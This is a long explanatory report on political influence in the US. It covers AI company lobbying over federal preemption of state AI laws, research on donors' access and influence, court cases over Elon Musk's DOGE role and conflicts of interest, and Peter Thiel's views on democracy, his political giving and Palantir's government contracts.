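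AI companies also lobby state legislators, and they do not always want the same thing. Anthropic supported an AI safety bill in Massachusetts, while OpenAI wrote to lawmakers there to suggest a requirement closer to one in an Illinois bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

Former officials are valuable to lobbying firms because they know both the procedure and the people. Two of the Covington lawyers who wrote the post on the moratorium used to work for the Senate, one as a policy director for Edward Kennedy and the other as chief counsel to a committee. The firm now advertises their help with drafting legislation. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists'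 expertise had not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for access.

### For and against

Legislators need the information lobbyists provide. Few legislators could explain how an audit of an AI model should work, and many of the people who could explain it work for AI companies. Safety groups also lobby, and the comments on the June draft seem to have improved it. The First Amendment protects everyone's right to petition the government, including companies'.

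A single national rule has merits. An AI model is the same product in every state, and a start-up cannot afford to follow 50 sets of rules as easily as Google can. If Congress does nothing, California's legislature may end up setting the rules for companies and users in other states, whose residents cannot vote for its members.

The 2025 proposals are hard to defend on these grounds, because they would have suspended state laws without putting a comparable federal law in their place. One federal standard would be simpler than 50 state ones, but these proposals would mostly have removed rules. States can also test ideas before Congress adopts them. For example, the damage thresholds in Anthropic's draft mirror those in California's laws.

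Relying on lobbyists for information is a problem because they choose what to supply. Companies can pay for a continuous presence in Washington, but most people affected by AI cannot. An early draft can also determine which questions are debated later. Outsiders could criticise Anthropic's text only because someone leaked it, and the company then agreed to change it within days.

### Do donors get a hearing?

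Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who found that campaign contact hardly changes votes, also tested whether donations bring access. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), they worked with a liberal campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its local members, all of whom had given money to campaigns. The researchers told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that the visitors were constituents.

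Of the offices that knew they would be meeting donors, 12.5% offered the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the other offices. When other senior aides are counted, donors were offered a senior person three to four times as often. The requests were otherwise the same, so the mention of donations must have caused the difference. The numbers are small, though. Roughly eight offices offered their most senior people to donors and three offered them to the other group, and most offices offered nobody senior to either group.

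The donors in the experiment were ordinary people, not billionaires. If they get better access, someone who can fund a super PAC presumably does too, but the experiment does not show how much better. The head of a leading AI company would probably get a meeting without donating, because of what he knows and how many people he employs. The study also tracked only meetings, so it does not show whether any member's vote changed.

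### Who gets their way?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page looked at outcomes instead, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether Americans favoured a change in national policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and those at the 90th percentile, and worked out where 43 powerful interest groups stood. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

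The views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well on their own, but their effect nearly vanished when Gilens and Page put them into one equation with the views of the affluent and the positions of interest groups. With each influence measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the coefficient was 0.03 for middle-income people, 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported. Newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy, though the article did not use that word for its conclusion.

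Other political scientists soon went back to the same data. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that most rich and most middle-income people were on the same side of 1,594 of the questions, or 90%. On the 185 where they differed, the rich got their way 53% of the time:

185 × 0.53 ≈ 98 wins for the rich

185 × 0.47 ≈ 87 wins for the middle

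That is a gap of 11 policies over about two decades. Omar Bashir (2015) also objected that the two groups' opinions move so closely together that the equation can't easily separate their effects. His simulations suggested that it badly underestimates the influence of the middle. The equation also explains only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

Gilens and Page replied that people who get what they want only when the affluent want it too have no power of their own. This is a fair point, because someone can win often by luck. They also objected to counting wins by majority, which treats a two-point gap between the groups the same as a 30-point gap. Gilens had earlier found that when the groups were at least ten points apart, policy followed the affluent and hardly responded to people with middle incomes. Still, the critics have shown that the original result is too fragile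 to support the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence.

Neither side of this argument measured the views of billionaires. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 a year, and opinion surveys include almost no one with a billionaire's fortune. Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 wealthy people around Chicago, typically worth several million dollars, and reported in 2013 that they were much less supportive than the general public of government spending on jobs and health care. The very rich may therefore disagree with middle-income people more often than those at the 90th percentile do. The interest-group figure is more relevant to the AI companies, but those groups included unions and pensioners' organizations, and the data end in 2002.

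### What has stopped preemption so far

Republicans who put their states first have done the most to stop federal preemption of state AI laws. Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, calls preemption the party's biggest internal divide on technology, because Republican states are passing AI laws too and their governors defend them. Without those Republicans, the industry would have needed support from Democrats, who wanted federal rules in return. Trump's opposition to regulation made that deal difficult, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress in September.

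Stopping Congress from acting is also much easier than making it act. Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues followed 98 issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). On most of them, nothing changed over several years, and the side with more money was not much more likely to win. Gridlock usually helps companies that fear new federal rules, but here it has worked against them because state laws stay in force until Congress overrides them.

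Voters had little direct part in this, but the midterms will affect what comes next. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, and Trahan has already started to change the terms of the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November she published a summary calling for "floor preemption", under which federal rules would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Companies would still have to follow any stricter state rules, which is close to the patchwork they wanted to avoid. They would probably also go to court over which state laws count as stricter.

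To pass such a bill, Democrats would need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. The companies have more reason to accept one than they did in 2025, since they can no longer expect Congress to override state laws without asking for anything in return. The Justice Department's task force can still sue states, and those that cannot afford a long case may rewrite their laws before a judge rules, as Colorado did.

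## Elon Musk's role in the federal government and the court cases against it

In January 2025 Musk, who had just spent about $291 million on the 2024 elections, took a post in the federal government. For about four months he was the public leader of a campaign that cancelled contracts, pushed out staff and closed an agency. People who lost money or jobs sued, arguing that he had no legal right to the power he was using.

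### How Trump set up DOGE

On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, Trump signed an executive order creating DOGE. The order renamed the US Digital Service, a White House technology office created in 2014, and placed a temporary organisation inside it that would run until 4 July 2026. A federal law lets presidents create temporary organisations for a specific study or project. Trump cited no law authorising the permanent office that housed the temporary one, as Judge Tanya Chutkan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia pointed out in *State of New Mexico v. Elon Musk* (2025).

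Officially, DOGE's main task was to modernise government software. But the order also required agencies to open all their unclassified records to DOGE and to set up a DOGE team in each agency. By 26 February Trump had signed five more orders that widened its role. One of them stopped agencies from filling a vacancy if their DOGE team leader objected, unless the agency head overruled the objection.

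Formally, Musk was a senior adviser to the president and a special government employee, an official appointed to serve no more than 130 days in a year under lighter ethics rules than regular staff. The White House said that he did not run DOGE, and on 25 February it named Amy Gleason as acting administrator. Government lawyers could not tell a judge who had held that job for the previous five weeks. Trump, however, said publicly that he had "put a man named Elon Musk in charge".

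### What the states said he did

Fourteen states sued Musk and DOGE on 13 February 2025. Much of their complaint came from Musk's posts and press reports. They said he called officials at USAID, the US Agency for International Development, on 1 February, pressed them to let DOGE staff into the building and threatened to call federal marshals. The next day he posted that he had spent the weekend "feeding USAID into the woodchipper". DOGE staff then gave the agency's acting leaders a list of 58 people, nearly all senior career officials, to put on leave. Within a day USAID was sending almost its entire workforce home.

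The states made similar claims about 17 agencies. They said that the acting Treasury secretary refused to halt payments, that DOGE staff warned him of "legal risk", and that he was soon on leave. DOGE then gained access to the system that pays out Social Security, Medicare and tax refunds. On 7 February, DOGE announced that it had ended 199 contracts worth $250 million. The states also blamed Musk for an email that offered more than 2.3 million federal workers and contractors pay until September if they resigned. He had sent Twitter's staff a similar offer with the same title after he bought the company.

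Musk's involvement in these events is undisputed. The legal argument is about whether he made the decisions or only advised the people who did.

### The Appointments Clause

The states relied on a sentence in the Constitution about how the president fills government posts. The argument has four steps:

1. The Appointments Clause covers "officers", and the Supreme Court defines an officer as someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority. An agency may hire ordinary employees however it likes.
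2. An officer is "inferior" if he works under someone whom the Senate has confirmed. One who answers only to the president is a "principal" officer.
3. Only the president can appoint a principal officer, and only with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers alone.
4. If a person uses an officer's power without a valid appointment, a court can cancel what he did.

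The states said that Musk decided whether whole agencies survived and reported only to Trump. If that is true, he was a principal officer and needed Senate confirmation, which he never received.

Musk never went through Senate confirmation. A Republican Senate would probably have confirmed him, but he would first have had to publish his finances, agree with ethics officials on what to sell or stay away from, and answer senators' questions under oath. He did none of this, even though he owned companies that the government both paid and regulated.

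The government replied that Musk was an adviser and held no office, so the Appointments Clause did not apply. It argued that Congress had not created his position or given it any powers, and it cited presidents from Andrew Jackson to Barack Obama who relied on advisers without asking the Senate. Chutkan called this reading circular, because it would protect a president best when he had the least legal authority to create the post. On that logic, she wrote, he could appoint a "Prime Minister" who vetoed or rewrote laws. Her answer seems right, because the clause would be close to useless if a president could avoid Senate confirmation by creating a post without Congress.

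She also rejected the claim that a 130-day employee is too temporary to be an officer. The statute defines a special government employee as "an officer or employee", and the Supreme Court had treated a temporary independent counsel as an officer.

The government's best argument was that properly appointed officials had approved the cuts. In 1987 an appeals court upheld layoffs planned by an unappointed staff member because an official with the legal power to order them had the final say. Judge Chutkan thought the states were describing the reverse, with Musk giving the officials orders. At that stage of a case, though, a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' account is true. It would take evidence to establish whether Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting head of USAID, chose to close the agency or merely signed what Musk had decided.

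### The USAID case

A judge first examined such evidence in a Maryland lawsuit that 26 current and former USAID workers filed anonymously. On 18 March 2025 Judge Theodore Chuang found that Musk and DOGE had probably violated the Constitution. CBS News reported that he ordered them to restore current staff's access to email and payment systems. He also barred them from doing anything more to shut USAID down.

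Chuang's ruling under the Appointments Clause depended on two decisions, closing USAID's headquarters and taking down its website, because he found no approval of either by the agency's own officials. The government had documents showing that those officials had approved the contract cancellations, the leave and the layoffs, and Chuang accepted that they probably had.

Ten days later, the Fourth Circuit appeals court suspended the order in *J. Does 1-26 v. Elon Musk* (2025). Judge Marvin Quattlebaum wrote that Musk had probably acted as an adviser carrying out the president's policies. Rubio and his deputy had taken charge of USAID before the headquarters closed, and social media posts did not prove that Musk had overruled them. Quattlebaum accepted that Musk's role was unusual, but wrote that "unconventional does not necessarily equal unconstitutional". He added that the workers might still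 find better evidence.

Judge Roger Gregory agreed to suspend the order only because the workers had sued Musk and DOGE but not USAID or its leaders. He thought Musk was an officer. He also thought the closure was illegal whoever had ordered it, because Congress wrote USAID into law in 1998 and only Congress could abolish it. In 2024 Congress had raised the agency's funding and required officials to consult its committees before reorganising it. Chuang found that they had announced the closure without doing so.

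Gregory's point about the defendants mattered because the workers had sued Musk, who seemed to be in charge, but not the officials with the legal power to close USAID. A judge therefore could not order those officials to reopen it. By 1 July 2025 USAID had stopped operating as a separate agency, and the State Department had taken over what was left.

The suit continued as a class action. In February 2026 Chuang ruled that Musk must answer questions under oath from the workers' lawyers because there was "no alternative" (Bravender, *Judge orders Musk deposition over DOGE's agency takedown*, 2026). The government had cited the apex doctrine, which the Yale Journal on Regulation describes as a rule against questioning high-ranking officials except in exceptional circumstances. The doctrine was an awkward fit because the government also said Musk held no office, although a senior adviser can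 be high-ranking without one. On 4 March the Fourth Circuit blocked the questioning, two to one. The majority thought Chuang had been wrong to find that the workers had no other way to get the information (Bloomberg Government, *Elon Musk Deposition Blocked by Appeals Court in DOGE Fight*, 2026).

### New Mexico v. Musk

The states' case in Washington moved more slowly. They asked Chutkan for an immediate order barring DOGE from agencies' data and from dismissing staff. She refused on 18 February 2025, five days after they sued, because they had not shown clear evidence of imminent harm that a court could not repair later. This is the ordinary test for an emergency order, but it suits a dispute over one decision better than a campaign in which nobody outside DOGE knew which agency would be next.

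On 12 March the judge ordered Musk and DOGE to hand over documents and answer written questions. Two weeks later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended the order and told her to decide first whether the case could go ahead. On 27 May she ruled that it could, but she removed Trump as a defendant because courts cannot direct how a president performs his official duties. Musk announced the next day that he was leaving the government. By July the states no longer wanted the documents they had asked for in March, according to the D.C. Circuit's *In re Musk* (2025), and they later withdrew their case.

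Four non-profit groups continued a similar suit: the Japanese American Citizens League, the Sierra Club, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Asian American advocacy group OCA. They had to prove harm to their own members. One member had cancelled school trips to national parks because no staff were left to give guided tours.

Chutkan ruled on their suit, *State of New Mexico v. Musk*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on 23 March 2026. She allowed the claims that Musk held an office without a valid appointment and that DOGE had acted with no legal authority at all to proceed. She dismissed two other claims, one because it lumped together the actions of sixteen agencies and the other because it presented violations of ordinary statutes as violations of the Constitution.

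She also ruled that Musk's departure did not end the case, since a court could still cancel policies he had started if they were causing harm. But she could not restore past grants, because Congress sends those disputes to a court that handles government contracts, and she could not reinstate dismissed workers, who must go to employment boards. Even if the groups win, she can only strike down DOGE's policies and forbid new cuts. She turned down their request for fast access to evidence but let them ask again.

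### Access to data

In the spring of 2025 another Maryland judge, Ellen Hollander, restricted DOGE's access to Social Security records, which include Americans' earnings and medical histories. The Supreme Court suspended her limits that June. The full Fourth Circuit threw them out in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal*.

Three months earlier, the Justice Department had admitted that some of what it had told Hollander was wrong. DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server the agency had not approved, and one had signed an agreement with a group that wanted to use voter rolls to overturn election results. Hollander has since refused to cancel an inquiry into whether DOGE disobeyed her, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*. The admission is also a reason to be careful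 about the earlier rulings, because judges relied on the government's account of DOGE's work.

Other data cases have had mixed results. A proposed class action on behalf of federal employees whose personal details DOGE staff received is going ahead, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*. In September 2026 a judge dismissed the states' suit over the Treasury's payment systems because DOGE had ended and there was too little evidence that it had withheld payments, according to *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended* (Moore, 2026), an article on the conservative site RedState.

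### Conflicts of interest

Musk's companies had received at least $38 billion in federal contracts, loans, subsidies and tax credits over about twenty years, according to a *Washington Post* count in February 2025. SpaceX launches NASA's astronauts and the Pentagon's satellites. DOGE was also cutting agencies that regulated his businesses.

The main federal law on conflicts of interest, section 208 of the criminal code, covers special government employees as well as regular staff. An official commits a crime if he takes part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter when he knows it will affect his own finances or those of a company he runs. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if he broke the law wilfully. The official who appointed him can waive the rule in writing if the interest is too small to affect his judgement. That finding would be hard to make about Musk,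 and the White House published no waiver for him.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a "particular matter". A contract with SpaceX plainly does, but a plan to shrink the whole government does not, because it affects too many people in too many ways. Much of DOGE's work falls between the two. On 7 February 2025, as his aides moved into the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Musk posted "CFPB RIP". The bureau supervises payment apps, and X had announced one ten days earlier. A prosecutor could argue that Musk was helping to close his own regulator. His lawyers would answer that the bureau oversees every large bank and that any gain to X was remote.

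Air traffic control is a clearer example. That same month Musk posted on X that a Verizon communications system was failing and putting air travellers at risk, while the Federal Aviation Administration was testing terminals from his own Starlink. He later acknowledged that another company ran the old system. Replacing one supplier with another is a "particular matter" under federal conflict-of-interest law. But his post does not prove that he took part in the agency's decision, and no public evidence shows that he did.

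The White House said that Musk would excuse himself if he came across a conflict, which left him to decide for himself whether he had one. As a special government employee, he could file his financial disclosure confidentially, so outsiders could not check it. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who normally investigate such complaints inside agencies. Private parties cannot sue under section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law. Only the Justice Department can enforce it, and the department answers to the president who appointed Musk. It has not charged him. The usual time limit for charges is five years, so a new administration in 2029 would have about a year to act on what he did in early 2025, unless Trump pardons him first.

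Democratic staff on a Senate investigations subcommittee estimated in April 2025 that Musk's companies faced at least $2.37 billion in possible penalties from federal agencies when Trump took office. This opposition party estimate of what Musk stood to gain does not show that he used his position to avoid paying, and no court has found that he did.

### The president's programme

Supporters of DOGE say that Musk was doing what voters had chosen, because Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to put him in charge of an efficiency commission. Executive power belongs to the president, who could have dismissed Musk at any time. Musk said that before closing USAID he asked Trump several times, "are you sure?", and that Trump said yes. Opponents quoted this to show that Musk was directing the closure, but it is also good evidence that Trump made the final decision. In July 2025 Congress also approved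 some of the cuts by cancelling about $8 billion in foreign aid that it had already voted for.

This is a good answer to the charge that an unelected billionaire seized power on his own. It is weaker as a legal defence, because winning an election does not let a president close an agency that Congress created. The same voters elected a Congress, which could have abolished USAID by passing a law. Gregory's opinion is hard to answer on this point, and Quattlebaum did not try, writing that the court would not give a view on claims against people who were not in the case.

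### What ended Musk's role

| Date | Days since DOGE began | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | 15 | USAID tells nearly all staff that they are going on leave |
| 18 February | 29 | Chutkan refuses an emergency order |
| 18 March | 57 | Chuang orders a halt to the closure of USAID |
| 28 March | 67 | The Fourth Circuit suspends his order |
| 27 May | 127 | Chutkan allows the states' case to continue |
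| 30 May | 130 | Musk leaves the government |
| 1 July | 162 | USAID stops operating as a separate agency |
| 23 March 2026 | 427 | Chutkan allows two of the non-profit groups' claims to continue |

Only one ruling directly restrained Musk at USAID. It came six weeks after the agency had told nearly all its staff to go on leave, and it lasted ten days. By the end of 2025 the federal government had over a quarter of a million fewer employees than in January. Many of those who left had accepted the resignation offer, and no ruling on Musk's appointment would return them to their jobs. Total federal spending still rose by about $300 billion that year.

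Politics and business limited Musk more than judges did. On 6 March 2025, after several cabinet members had clashed with him, Trump told them that they, not Musk, had the final say over their departments. The lawsuits may have contributed to this decision, since the government was telling judges the same thing. On 1 April the candidate Musk backed lost the Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Three weeks later Tesla reported a 71% fall in quarterly profit, and Musk promised investors he would cut his government work to a day or two a week.

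Musk left on the day his 130 days as a special government employee ran out, counting every day since the inauguration. The limit had some effect, though it was not an absolute bar. Trump could have made him a regular employee, but Musk would then have had to disclose his finances publicly and accept stricter limits on outside work. Because he ran several companies, these requirements were probably a stronger reason to leave than any court order.

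DOGE faded after Musk left. In November 2025 the government's personnel director, Scott Kupor, told Reuters that it no longer existed as a central body. But around the turn of the year, Gleason indicated in a declaration to Chutkan that it was still running.

By early December 2026 no court had given a final ruling on whether Musk held an office unlawfully, and he had not testified in the USAID case. In October the Supreme Court agreed to hear a related dispute (CBS News, *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access DOGE records*). The watchdog group CREW wants DOGE's files under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers a White House office only if it has substantial independent authority. The government says DOGE had none. In its brief, CREW (2026) asks the justices to allow a limited search for evidence on that point, which would also help the people suing Musk.

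Congress may question Musk before the courts do. From January 2027 Democrats will chair the committees of both houses, and a committee can subpoena him without a judge's approval. If he refused to appear, the committee would have to ask the Justice Department to prosecute him or sue to enforce the subpoena.

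## Peter Thiel's views on democracy and his political patronage

Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal like Elon Musk, has never run for office and has spent far less than Musk on elections. Musk held a government post for four months, but a former employee of Thiel's is now vice president. Thiel is a German-born American investor worth more than $30 billion, according to Motycka's *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*. He was the first outside investor in Facebook and co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. Unlike most large donors, he has published his doubts about democracy, and many of his critics treat an essay he wrote in 2009 as the plan behind everything he has funded since.

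### The 2009 essay

In April 2009 Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, devoted an issue to how libertarians could get the society they want. In the opening essay, *Beyond Folk Activism* (2009), Patri Friedman called ordinary campaigning, including Ron Paul's run for president, useless for achieving liberty. Friedman ran the Seasteading Institute, which aimed to build self-governing communities at sea and had Thiel as a donor. Thiel replied with *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009).

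Thiel wrote that he still held the goals of his teens and still opposed "confiscatory taxes", totalitarian governments and the belief that everyone must die. But he had changed his mind about how to reach those goals: "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." As a student at Stanford he had started a newspaper to argue for his views, and it mostly persuaded people who already agreed with him. He concluded that capitalism "simply is not that popular with the crowd". He blamed the 2008 financial crisis on too much debt and on a government that insured people against their own risks, and he saw the government respond with more debt and more of that insurance. He decided that trying to educate voters was futile.

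Thiel called the 1920s the last decade in which anyone could be genuinely optimistic about American politics. He caused most of the anger with his next sentence, which said that the growing number of people on welfare and the extension of the vote to women had since made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms, because both groups are "notoriously tough for libertarians".

Thiel did not propose taking the vote from anyone. He wanted libertarians to escape politics by building technology that opens up places governments do not control. He named the internet, outer space and the oceans, and thought settling the oceans was much more realistic than space travel. He wrote that politics and technology were in a "deadly race" and that the result might depend on "the effort of a single person".

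In a later note Thiel called his remark about women a commonplace observation about voting patterns. He said it was absurd to suggest that women would lose the vote or that this would solve anything. He added that no class of people should be disenfranchised, but that he had "little hope that voting will make things better". Jason Kuznicki, an editor at Cato, defended him on the same ground. According to the blogger djw's *libertarians and women* (2009), Kuznicki also admitted that he had put the issue together to make a radical branch of libertarianism face its critics.

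### Does the argument hold up?

Thiel's evidence shows that voters often reject libertarian policies. To show that freedom and democracy are incompatible, he would need evidence that voters nearly always reject such policies, and they don't. Americans twice elected Ronald Reagan, under whom the top rate of income tax fell from 70% to 28%. Switzerland and New Zealand, both democracies, usually rank near the top of the Fraser Institute's index of economic freedom. In November 2026 Californians, who mostly vote for Democrats, wrote a ban on wealth taxes into their constitution.

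Thiel's history is doubtful too. Bismarck gave Germany the first national health insurance and state pensions in the 1880s, when an emperor chose the government and no woman could vote. American women voted slightly more Republican than men until the 1960s, so today's gender gap is a poor explanation for the New Deal.

Some research supports Thiel. John Lott and Lawrence Kenny found in 1999 that state governments began to spend more once women could vote. But Grant Miller found in 2008 that part of the extra money went to public health, and that child deaths fell by 8% to 15%. Thiel counts such spending as a loss of freedom. He gives no argument for this beyond his own definition of freedom, which leaves out the right to vote, whereas most people would say that women who gained the vote in 1920 became freer.

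Thiel's essay did not call for a dictatorship or an end to elections, so in that respect it is milder than its reputation. Wired treated it as open doubt about whether democracy is the best way to choose leaders, which seems fair. But the escape he proposed would also have affected people who stayed behind. He wrote that PayPal's founders had wanted a world currency free of government control, "the end of monetary sovereignty". If they had succeeded, elections would have continued, but voters everywhere would have lost their say over money, whether or not they used PayPal.

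### One world government

Thiel has since focused less on voting and more on power that nobody can escape. In a 2022 interview with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, he criticised China as a totalitarian one-party state and compared California's government to Saudi Arabia's, saying both waste enormous wealth. Many conservatives who believe in elections would make the same criticisms.

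By October 2024 Thiel had a larger theory about the Antichrist, which he set out in a second interview with the Hoover Institution and later in a series of lectures in San Francisco, Paris, Rome and Nashville. In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a deceiver who comes to power before the end of the world. Thiel uses the name for a person, an ideology or a system that aims at a single world state.

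Thiel's argument against world government starts from dangers that most people accept, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written that such dangers call for effective global governance, because one country's rules cannot stop people elsewhere from building a dangerous technology. Thiel thinks a frightened public would agree to this in return for "peace and safety". To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, the world government would have to monitor "every keystroke everywhere". No rival state would remain to restrain it or take in people who wanted to leave. Thiel says people should fear both catastrophe and world government, but worry more about world government because hardly anyone does. He also thinks that halting technology would stop economic growth, and that people fighting over a fixed amount of wealth would turn to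 autocrats.

In Nashville in the autumn of 2026, Thiel presented efforts to regulate AI as a step towards a world government, according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026). The fear of such a government is respectable. Immanuel Kant, who wanted lasting peace between nations, warned in 1795 that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism. Thiel's argument is weak where it links regulation to world government. The state laws that AI companies have fought mostly require them to publish safety plans and report incidents. Governments have regulated medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants for decades, often under international agreements, and no world government has resulted.

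Thiel has also invested in the companies that such laws would affect. The online magazine Arc summarised his message as the claim that the Antichrist is anyone who opposes people like Peter Thiel. His financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Thiel still distrusts crowds, as he did in 2009. In the 2024 interview he said that Enlightenment thinkers believed in the wisdom of crowds and the Bible in their madness, and that a world state would be the largest crowd of all. He also wondered how high taxes would go if nobody could move away. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an institution that fails you, which he called exit, and staying to change it by complaining or voting, which he called voice. Thiel's idea of freedom is nearly all exit, which suits people who can afford to leave. This explains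 how he can sincerely fear tyranny and still care little about elections.

Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) makes the best case for Thiel. The libertarian magazine obtained recordings of the San Francisco series, in which he called himself a "humble classical liberal" and attacked financial surveillance and religious government. He also worried that JD Vance was "too close to the Pope". Yet he praised the CIA of the 1960s to the 1980s as a "rogue thing outside the State Department" and said that fighting communism had allowed people to do "some pretty bad stuff". These remarks are hard to reconcile with a fear of unchecked power. He gave his listeners no plan for resisting the Antichrist and told them to think for themselves.

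### Curtis Yarvin is a different case

Critics often attribute to Thiel the views of Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger who wants to replace American democracy with a chief executive who has the powers of a monarch. Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested in Yarvin's software company, and in emails that BuzzFeed News published in 2017, Yarvin claimed to have been coaching Thiel, though only his word supports this. Thiel told *The Atlantic* in 2023 that he did not think Yarvin's system would work, and that it would end up looking like Xi Jinping's China or Vladimir Putin's Russia. Thiel has compared start-ups to monarchies, but he has not publicly proposed running a country as one.

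Vance has publicly come closer to Yarvin's views than Thiel has. On a podcast in September 2021, Vance mentioned Yarvin's writing and said that if Trump returned to office, he should fire every mid-level civil servant, replace them with supporters, and defy the courts if they tried to stop him. Thiel had given $10 million to a super PAC for Vance that March, and he gave about $5 million more after the podcast. Thiel had known Vance for years and probably knew his views on this, though the donations don't show that he shared them.

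### The Gawker lawsuit

Thiel won his first big victory over an opponent in court. In 2007 the gossip site Gawker published an article saying that he was gay. When it later published part of a sex tape of the wrestler Hulk Hogan without his consent, Hogan sued, and Thiel secretly paid the lawyers. In 2016 a Florida jury awarded Hogan $140 million, and Gawker went bankrupt. Thiel later said he had spent about $10 million.

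In Thiel's defence, paying for someone else's lawsuit is generally legal in the United States, Gawker had done what Hogan accused it of, and few people wronged by a publisher could have afforded the case without help. The jurors did not know about Thiel, so his wealth could not have swayed them directly. But the public learned who was paying only after the verdict, because no law required Thiel to reveal it. Hogan's lawyers also dropped a claim that Gawker's insurer might have covered, which makes more sense for someone trying to ruin the company than for someone trying to collect the money. Any newspaper that angers a billionaire now has to consider that he might fund other people's lawsuits against it.

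Thiel took the verdict as a sign that the public mood had shifted and that Trump might win, according to González (2026), in *Peter Thiel, the tech oligarch who believes in the Antichrist*. That July he spoke for Trump at the Republican convention.

### Thiel's candidates

Despite what he had written about escaping politics, Thiel went on to give money to candidates for more than a decade. His donations included the following:

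| Election | Whom he backed | Approximate sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Ron Paul, for president | $2.6 million | Lost the Republican nomination |
| 2016 | Donald Trump, for president | $1 million to a super PAC | Won |
| 2020 | Kris Kobach, for the Senate in Kansas | $2 million | Lost the primary |
| 2022 | JD Vance, for the Senate in Ohio | $15 million | Won |
| 2022 | Blake Masters, for the Senate in Arizona | at least $15 million | Won the primary, lost the election |

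Thiel gave $4 million to several campaigns in 2016, according to *Peter Thiel's Latest Venture Is the American Government* (Read, 2020). He was also an early supporter of Ted Cruz, who later led the Senate's attempt to block state AI laws.

Vance is by far the most successful politician Thiel has backed. They met in 2011 after Thiel spoke at Yale Law School, where Vance was a student. Vance later worked at Mithril Capital, one of Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel put money into the fund that Vance then started. In early 2021 Thiel went with him to see Trump, whom Vance had harshly criticised in 2016. Vance was trailing in the Republican Senate primary until Trump endorsed him in April 2022. He won the primary with 32% of the vote and the seat in November by about six points. In 2024 Trump chose him as his running mate.

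Trump's endorsement probably mattered more than Thiel's $15 million. But Thiel had helped repair relations between Trump and Vance, and his money kept Vance in the race long enough to be worth endorsing. The money also went into a crowded primary, where a few points can decide the winner and spending tends to work better than in a general election. Musk spent about fourteen times as much on Ken Paxton in 2026 and lost.

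Like JD Vance, Blake Masters had worked for Thiel, had a Thiel-funded super PAC and won Trump's endorsement. He lost the 2022 Arizona Senate race to the Democratic incumbent, Mark Kelly, by about five points. Thiel can help an unknown candidate win a nomination, but he has shown much less ability to persuade a general electorate.

Thiel gave nothing to Trump's 2024 campaign, but has since returned to politics with smaller gifts, including $3 million to oppose California's billionaire tax. He funded Vice President Vance's career, but their relationship does not seem to give him control of the administration. In a recording that surfaced in October 2026, Thiel said that Trump's war with Iran should never have happened, as McHardy (2026) reported in *MAGA Billionaire Caught Turning on Trump in Leaked Audio*. He also doubted that the United States could win, according to La Nación's *Peter Thiel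 cuestiona la guerra con Irán y lanza una inquietante advertencia* (2026).

### Palantir's government contracts

Thiel chairs Palantir, and Alex Karp runs it. The company's software combines records from separate databases so that soldiers, police officers or hospital managers can search them together. The CIA's venture capital arm was an early investor, and the American government is still its largest customer, paying it about $1.9 billion in 2025. That year the US Army merged 75 contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon also raised the limit on Palantir's contract for Maven, a system that uses AI to find targets, to about $1.3 billion, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement ordered a $30 million system for tracking migrants. NHS England agreed in 2023 to pay a group led by Palantir up to £330 million over seven years to connect hospital data.

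As with Musk and SpaceX, the ban on donations by federal contractors does not stop Thiel from giving his own money. That makes it reasonable to ask whether his politics won Palantir its contracts, but no public evidence shows that they did. Palantir's breakthrough with the Army came through a court ruling in October 2016, before Trump's election. A federal judge found that the Army had broken the law by planning to build its own system without properly considering commercial products. Palantir's government business also grew under Joe Biden, and Karp supported the Democrats in 2024. However, its contracts have grown fastest since 2025, under an administration that includes many people Thiel knows.

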